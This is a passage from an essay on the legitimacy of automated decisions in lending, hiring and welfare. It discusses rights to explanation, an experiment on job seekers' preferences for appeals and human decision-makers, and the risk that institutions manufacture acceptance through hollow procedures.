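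Buijsman's preferred solution is to change which decisions AI systems make. At one health insurer, which Zerilli and colleagues describe, a system scores incoming claims and pays the high-scoring ones automatically. An employee assesses the rest without the system's help and pays many of them. Nobody has to explain the model to a refused claimant, because a person refused the claim and can give the reasons. The £5,000 lender could likewise approve everyone below 15% and pass the others to an employee who does not see their scores. This would cost money, and it would reduce mistakes only if the employee judged those harder cases at least as well as the model does.

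### When a checkable explanation costs accuracy

The accuracy-first view is stronger if explanations make decisions worse, and Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that in some settings they do. They start from informed self-advocacy, the interest that other philosophers use to defend a right to explanation. Someone who understands a decision can present her case, plan around the rules and hold the decision-maker to account. Cordasco and Véliz say an explanation serves that interest only if it is reliable, meaning that it reflects the real reasons, and verifiable, meaning that somebody else can check it.

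Reliability and verifiability are easy to achieve when an institution has fixed its criteria in advance. A housing authority that refuses anyone with assets above $100,000 can truthfully give that as its reason, and a rejected family can check the sum. Cordasco and Véliz argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended environments, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria while deciding. They hold that this applies to human decision-makers and, in a structurally similar way, to AI systems.

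In an invented example, a design firm has a panel argue over portfolios, and 70 of every 100 people it hires turn out well. Much of what the panel notices is hard to describe in a way an outsider could check, but the firm has to explain each rejection. It may be true that a candidate's work lacked judgement, but she cannot check that. She could check a claim that she had two years' less experience than the winner, but that was not why the firm rejected her. The firm could give reasons that are both true and checkable by judging candidates only on things like experience and qualifications, but then perhaps 55 of every 100 hires would turn out well.

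Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to such explanations, because the right would systematically lower the quality of decisions. They accept that institutions sometimes owe people these explanations anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust, so their argument does not excuse an employer who uses the panel's intuition to hide discrimination.

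It is uncertain how much accuracy is at stake. Buijsman notes that researchers who tested for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, including in public policy and fraud detection, have not found a clear one. But they measured how explainable the models were, not whether a refused applicant could verify a reason. Babic and colleagues add that a simple model as good as a complex one can be hard to find and may not exist.

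Lending seems to fall somewhere between the housing authority and the design firm. The lender knows in advance that it cares about repayment, but it learned which facts predict repayment by searching its records. A duty to give checkable reasons might push it towards fewer and plainer factors, which could make its estimates less accurate. Requiring it to show people their data would not have this drawback, since correcting the record of the £5,000 applicant's debts improves the estimate.

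### Eight choices between hiring systems

None of this shows how much accuracy applicants would give up for a better procedure, and most experiments cannot, because they keep performance fixed or ask people to judge decisions about somebody else. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt varied procedure and performance separately and asked participants to judge systems that would assess them.

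They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three-quarters of whom said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would rather face. A computer set six features of each system at random and independently of one another:

- who decided: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants whom the AI had let through, or a human who received the AI's suggestions
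- the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected: about 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants got a meaningful explanation
- whether they could ask for a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out)
- whether a human would look again after a rejection (the appeal)
- whether someone independent audited the system for bias

In one pair, the choice was between an AI that decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10%, and a human who took the AI's suggestions, explained the decision and wrongly rejected 30%. Because the features were mixed at random, researchers can isolate what each one contributed across about 15,000 choices. Participants chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time, so offering an appeal raised the probability of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

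| Feature | Effect on probability of choice | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +0.287 | – |
| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +0.257 | – |
| Both kinds of human involvement combined | +0.272 | −0.046 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | – |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 |
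| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 |

Accuracy clearly mattered, but having a human decision-maker counted for about as much as the largest improvement in accuracy in the study, and the chance to appeal counted for more than half as much. On these averages, an employer that replaced its recruiters with a system making a third as many mistakes would gain about as much favour as it lost.

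The last column of the table bears on why people want these features. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, a system with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 300 and one with a 10% rate wrongly rejects 100. If appeals reverse half of these rejections, they help 150 people in the first system and 50 in the second. Anyone who values an appeal purely as a remedy for mistakes should find it only a third as valuable in the more accurate system. But an appeal raised the probability that a system was chosen by 0.150 when the error rate was 10%, and by practically the same amount when it was 30%.

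A small or noisy study can miss a real change, so the researchers used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. They then checked whether the 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of changes compatible with the data, lay entirely within those limits. For the appeal, the interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, so it passed easily, as did the opt-out. The bias audit and the explanation also passed, though 0.05 is a generous limit for the audit, whose whole effect was 0.068.

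Human involvement failed the test, because its interval ran from −0.067 to −0.025. Having a human raised the probability of choice by about 0.29 when the system wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified applicants, but by only 0.24 when it rejected 30%. This is surprising, because if people wanted a human to catch mistakes, they should have wanted one most when mistakes were common. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop cautiously, which was not statistically significant under a different standard model.

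When the AI screens applicants first, the human sees only those it lets through and so cannot reverse a wrongful rejection. Participants still valued that human nine-tenths as much as one who could see every application, and the difference did not grow with the error rate. Some participants may not have thought through what screening meant. If they had, they wanted a person to decide for reasons that had little to do with reversing the AI's rejections.

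### What the hiring experiment leaves open

The results fit the finding by Lind, Kanfer and Earley that people value having a say even when it comes too late to affect the decision. They do not prove that applicants care about respect, because applicants who value appeals only for correcting errors could produce the same pattern if they expect appeals to work badly in bad systems.

Each percentage point of wrongful rejections changed the probability of choice by about 0.014. An appeal that reversed every mistake would therefore be worth about 0.14 in a system with a 10% error rate and about 0.43 in one with a 30% rate. Participants' choices implied a value of about 0.15 in both. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they would have to believe that appeals correct virtually every mistake in the better system and only about a third in the worse one. Wang and colleagues warn against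 treating their effects as exact exchange rates, so these figures are only indicative, but they suggest that error correction is an incomplete explanation of why participants valued appeals.

Participants in the study learned that a second review was available but not how often it succeeded. Every system also made errors. Even at the lowest error rate, 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants lost out, so a participant who feared being one of them had a practical reason to want an appeal. Participants gave up nothing to get any feature, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. They also stated preferences between imaginary systems and could not refuse both, so the study cannot show how many would pass up a real job because the employer heard no appeals.

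There are signs that many would not. The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way. The average was 2.85, slightly below the midpoint. Willingness to apply to such an employer averaged 3.24, and 7.8% of participants doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. An employer therefore cannot conclude from receiving many applications that applicants think its system is legitimate.

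Participants valued a bias audit least, but New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires one. The law also requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but not to provide one. An audit may still be a reasonable choice for lawmakers, because it can detect a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could see, and people may benefit a lot from a feature that doesn't appeal to them much.

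The strong preference for humans seems to contradict the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues, where a human check had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the bank's employee only supervised the algorithm, while the human in their own study made the decision. Forcing people to choose between two systems may also bring out preferences that asking them to rate one system does not.

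### Outcomes against process

An accurate decision may not be the one a person wants. A perfectly accurate lender would still refuse everyone who was going to default, and those people might care more about the refusal than about the error rate or the letter. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked 929 people about four cases in which an AI system shared out resources. The researchers varied whether the result was favourable and whether people learned a little, a moderate amount or a lot about how the system worked.

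A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the decision fair, trusted the system, accepted its decisions and intended to use it. The researchers had expected a moderate amount of information to work best, but they found evidence against any overall effect of transparency. These results seem to count against the view that clear reasons are enough. However, Henning and Langenbach studied only refusals, and the reasons that worked best in their study applied a rule to the applicant's own case. An overall effect is also an average that includes people who got what they wanted, and they may have had little use for an explanation.

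Brockner and Wiesenfeld found in 1996 that the fairness of a procedure matters most to people whose outcome is bad. If that holds for AI decisions, a survey of all of a lender's customers would understate how much procedure matters to those it refuses a loan.

The answer may also depend on whether people are judging their own case. In a study by Nussberger and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, people rating AI systems from the outside wanted interpretable decisions at every accuracy level but thought interpretability less important as accuracy rose, which gives the accuracy-first view some support. However, job seekers choosing a system for themselves valued an explanation about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30%.

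*Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), the largest comparison of the two, also surveyed observers rather than people awaiting a decision. Its 9,000 participants chose between decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release, and the study varied how well each decision-maker performed. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that people often prefer humans, though the preference can depend on performance and context.

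## Whether acceptance shows that a decision deserves it

The job seekers who chose between hiring systems, like the observers in Bansak and Paulson's study, reported what they preferred. Suppose the £5,000 lender acts on such research by including an individual reason, a courteous closing line and a way to appeal in its refusal letters. Its surveys then show that most refused applicants consider the process fair. The lender has learned something about its applicants, but whether it has learned anything about its process depends on why the ratings rose.

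### A hearing in an empty courtroom

MacCoun describes an injury case that a colleague saw in an American court. The lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the plaintiff would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the terms that the lawyers had already agreed on.

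Critics of procedural justice research worry about such cases, which they call "false consciousness", a Marxist term. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, uses the psychologist John Jost's definition of it as false beliefs that run against a person's own social interest and so help to keep that person or their group at a disadvantage. Ron Cohen's narrower term, "fabrications of justice", covers only false beliefs that the people who profit from an injustice deliberately instil in its victims.

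The plaintiff's story may not fit either definition. If the settlement was good and she knew the terms were fixed, the judge did her a kindness. If she mistook the performance for a real hearing and would have won far more at trial, the performance cost her money. Her satisfaction would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened.

Cohen made the argument about workplaces in 1985. Employers and employees have conflicting interests, so a firm may let its staff take a small part in decisions mainly to win their loyalty. The sociologist Erving Goffman had noticed something similar in 1952 among confidence tricksters, who "cool out" a victim by helping him accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did much the same. One technique is to offer a lesser status as consolation, as when someone asks a rejected lover to stay friends. A lender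 that refuses a loan and invites the applicant to join a "credit-building programme" may be helping her or cooling her out, and the invitation could look the same either way.

Fox also criticises the researchers, because the finding that people care about procedures can turn into advice that they should, and then into a suggestion that authorities draw attention away from results. Lind, Kanfer and Earley, who found that students valued speaking even after a decision was final, saw the danger themselves. They expected the effect to be stronger when a decision-maker hides that nobody's views will count, unlike their experimenter, who had openly told those students that the goal would not change. They thought such concealment might well be more common in real life.

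### What automation makes cheaper

The judge at least had to listen. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's refused applicants appeal each year and a proper review takes an employee half an hour, or 500 hours in total. A language model could answer every appeal the same day, and thank the £5,000 applicant for explaining her stay in hospital, without changing her score.

The job seekers valued an appeal without knowing how often it would succeed, so an employer could probably win much of the same favour with one that never succeeds. An empty reference to regulations also raised ratings in the German experiment. A company could even mislead people without meaning to. If it tests 20 versions of a refusal letter and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, it may have picked the one that best hides its mistakes.

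In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give several reasons to expect mistaken beliefs about automated decisions in particular. People seldom reassess an institution they deal with every day. Automated systems seem objective, and their owners often keep the details secret. The paper also notes that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public.

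The critique has its own weaknesses. Fox quotes the objection that "false consciousness" is a patronising idea that scholars can use to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. People also see through some shams. Fox cites Cohen's observation that fake participation can backfire in a company, because employees recognise that managers control it, but rarely does so in court, where the decision-makers appear neutral. An automated lender is somewhere in between. Everyone knows that it lends for profit, but a score of 20% looks more like a measurement than a manager's opinion does.

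### Fair systems that people reject

A low rating can mislead as much as a high one. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. As Vredenburgh (2022) explains in *The Right to Explanation*, the system spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no income and was entitled to support.

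If the agency replaced Robodebt with a system that used people's real fortnightly earnings, made very few mistakes and had staff check every notice, many claimants would still distrust it. They would have good reason to, since they could not inspect the new system and the agency had wronged them with the old one. Their ratings would reflect the agency's history and be weak evidence about the new system.

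People also reject decisions for reasons unrelated to past wrongs. Fox cites research by Daly and Tripp suggesting that when people in organisations cannot see how decisions are made, they tend to judge fairness by the outcome. A fair process that nobody can observe would therefore look unfair to many of the people it disappoints. *When do fair procedures not matter* (2009) reports two studies, of 108 and 277 people, in which having a say did not make a procedure seem fairer when the outcome violated a central part of someone's identity. An applicant who prides herself on paying what she owes may be insulted by a 20% risk of default, and a hearing may not lessen the insult. Real improvements can also go largely unnoticed, as the officers' better conduct did in the trial of police training.

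The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that a person's mistaken belief that others do not treat her as an equal cannot by itself make her unequal. But if she cannot tell whether they treat her as an equal, then they do not. By this reasoning, when claimants wrongly distrust the agency's system, the agency does not owe them satisfaction and need not scrap an accurate system because they dislike it, but it does owe them a way to find out whether the system deserves their trust.

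People who distrust the agency will also distrust any accuracy figures it publishes. An audit by someone whom claimants' organisations helped to choose would be better evidence. Vredenburgh also argues that institutions should provide free experts and advocates, who can explain the rules and notice patterns of mistakes across many cases. Indiana did roughly the opposite when it automated its welfare eligibility process. People who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" could no longer ring a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing.

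Waiting for trust also harms claimants. If the agency's staff wrongly refuse 300 claims a year and the new system would wrongly refuse only 100, each year of delay deprives 200 people of money they are entitled to. The agency could reduce that harm by letting the system approve claims while staff decide the claims it doesn't approve, as the health insurer in Buijsman's example does.

### Who has the right to decide

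If acceptance does not make a decision legitimate, something else must. Lazar asks what any power is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. An institution can do well on the first two questions and fail on the third. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively. A brilliant investor who cares about her might manage her money much better than she does, but that gives him no right to take it over. They conclude that accuracy and fairness cannot make up for lacking the right to decide.

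The £5,000 lender has an easier case, because it is lending its own money. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that companies often hold such powers under a legitimate government's laws, and that these powers need no further approval. But they think the question of legitimacy arises again when automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes what the old one can do. Suppose the lender and most of its competitors bought their model from the same software company, whose engineers decided that occupation should count. The engineers would then affect the applicant's chances at most lenders, though neither she nor any public body had given them that role.

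Stone and Mittelstadt argue that applying for a loan is not enough to show consent, which must be informed and voluntary. Few applicants know how a lender's model works, and if every lender available to them uses one, they must accept it or go without a loan. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so consent does the least to justify decisions about the people who most need protection. Stone and Mittelstadt would rely on consent only for minor decisions.

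Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over how others may use power. For example, citizens could elect a legislature that decides whether lenders may consider occupation. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that a vote does not guarantee a good rule, but it gives the applicant some say over those with power over her.

### Reasons people could accept

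Another tradition focuses on the reasons for a decision. John Rawls thought that citizens should settle the basic terms of their constitution by appeal to reasons that no reasonable person would reject, whatever her religion or moral outlook. Binns has suggested that such "public reasons" could also limit automated decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons can settle the details. Reasonable people disagree, for instance, about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to avoid releasing one who is dangerous. They would probably also disagree about a 15% limit on default risk.

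Vredenburgh avoids this difficulty by asking whether people could reasonably reject the way an institution treats them, without requiring everyone to accept each rule. People who cannot avoid an institution with power over important parts of their lives can reasonably reject an arrangement that denies them informed self-advocacy. Cordasco and Véliz discuss this interest in being able to present one's case and plan around the rules.

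In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model that rated teachers and influenced which ones the city dismissed. The model was complex and its design was secret, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Even if the ratings had been accurate, teachers could not have worked towards a better one or spotted a mistake.

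Vredenburgh concludes that institutions must tell people the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and what generally helps people meet them. The reasons need not convince every reasonable citizen. The lender's break-even calculation would therefore count as a reason for the 15% limit, even if the applicant found it unconvincing. She would also need a way to appeal, because an explanation alone cannot overturn the decision.

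This duty also takes account of the burden on institutions. Vredenburgh lets them describe a complicated model with simpler general rules, but acknowledges that an inaccurate summary can give people an illusion of understanding. If a summary would be too inaccurate and the institution is imposing serious harms, the institution may have to give up the model. Karlan and Kugelberg argue against a general right to explanation, including versions based on public reason.

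Lazar holds that explanations are owed mainly to the whole political community, because its members authorise the use of power and must be able to check it. In one of his examples, a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. One of these residents orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the resident any authority, because he cannot prove that anyone appointed him.

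On this view, surveys of refused applicants cannot establish whether a decision was legitimate. Even if all of them were content, other citizens could still object that officials had used public power in a way nobody could check. Lazar requires only that the institution be able to explain its decisions, or its system as a whole, if the public asks, so it need not send a letter for every decision.

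Lazar's argument is about high-stakes power that governs people, so it applies more clearly to a welfare agency than to a single lender. A firm whose scores determined who could borrow from almost any bank would be more like the agency.

### Someone to answer for mistakes

Rules and reasons are little help if everyone involved can blame the computer. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, Lazar argues that institutions must also be able to show whose choices led to a decision. They need a record of who authorised each of those people, and for government power that record should lead back to the public. Robodebt shows why the rules also need scrutiny. Explaining its notices revealed a method of averaging income that, in Lazar's view, the agency had no right to use.

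The £5,000 applicant could reasonably want to know who set the 15% limit, who chose the model and who has to correct the record of her debts. Suppose the lender blames its software supplier, the supplier blames the credit agency that provided the data, and the agency replies that it only passes on what lenders report. All three replies could be accurate and still leave her with nobody responsible for correcting the mistake.

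### Why perceptions still matter

Procedural justice researchers have a good reply to the charge that they help authorities pacify people. MacCoun quotes Tyler's statement that the research is neutral about whether people ought to be more or less satisfied with legal authorities. Researchers can measure a belief without endorsing it. MacCoun grants this, but thinks the field has been reluctant to study how authorities might exploit its findings.

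Perceptions also have consequences. Tyler interviewed Chicago residents twice and found that their first assessments of the police and courts predicted their later obedience to the law better than their earlier obedience predicted their later assessments. In a Milwaukee experiment on domestic violence, suspects' views of how unfairly the police had behaved predicted further violence better than whether they were arrested. Neither result proves that fair treatment caused the difference, but both make it hard to dismiss perceptions as public relations. Disapproval can also force an institution to improve, and Stone and Mittelstadt mention the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

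Bowers and Robinson, in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), explain why authorities value this kind of acceptance so highly. People who consider an authority legitimate tend to defer to it even when they dislike a particular result, which gives it wide discretion. Deference lets a court that deserves it settle disputes without force, but it gives a bad court the same discretion, so a bad court has reason to manufacture acceptance. Bowers and Robinson also warn that the public's shared intuitions about justice can be wrong.

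People's perceptions of a procedure often follow its real features. In experiments that varied whether a decision-maker was biased and whether people could present their case, participants readily criticised plainly bad procedures. In the New Jersey arbitration programme, lawyers, who knew the system well, judged its fairness by much the same features as their clients did. A high rating is therefore some evidence of a decent procedure, but it becomes weaker evidence once an institution starts choosing procedures for their ratings.

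### Telling earned acceptance from manufactured acceptance

MacCoun suggests that researchers can study false consciousness without first deciding which outcomes are just, by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does.

The obvious way to check an appeals process is to see whether appeals change any decisions. But a low success rate proves little, because a careful lender would have few mistakes to correct. Suppose the £5,000 lender reverses ten refusals after 1,000 appeals. An independent reviewer rechecks 200 of the 990 failed appeals, chosen at random, and finds clear mistakes in 30, such as outdated debts. This suggests about 150 of the failed appeals should have succeeded, so the lender corrected roughly one mistake in 16. If the reviewer had found no mistakes, ten reversals would have been a good record.

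Researchers could also give half of the applicants the figures from the check and the other half only the lender's description of its appeal, then ask both groups how fair the process is. If the first group rates it no higher than a process without an appeal, the appeal was popular only because people didn't know the figures. If the first group still rates it higher, the result is harder to interpret. The students who spoke too late in the goal-setting experiment may have valued the courtesy of being listened to. Researchers should therefore also tell applicants whether anybody read their appeals.

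The timing of the survey matters too. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want, so a survey taken before the result may partly measure hope. MacCoun describes a study by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people preferred the procedure that seemed likely to bring them the best outcome, but afterwards judged it by how they had been treated. The later view may reflect experience, or it may be a way of accepting a loss. Surveying people at both times would at least show whether they approve of a procedure only once they can do nothing about it.

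Letters need a different test, which builds on the experiment by Britain's financial regulator on whether explanations help people spot mistakes. Researchers would send the same style of letter to people a lender had refused correctly and to people it had refused by mistake. If the letter raises acceptance from 40% to 60% in both groups, it persuades people without helping them judge whether the refusal was correct. A good letter would raise acceptance of the correct refusals and lower acceptance of the mistaken ones. A lender that looked only at average satisfaction might discard such a letter.

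MacCoun also wants researchers to study the authorities, including why they choose a procedure and how they present it to the public. The lender's internal reports would be a good place to start. If its managers receive a monthly count of complaints but no count of mistakes corrected, they have a reason to keep the appeal button even if nobody reads what applicants write.
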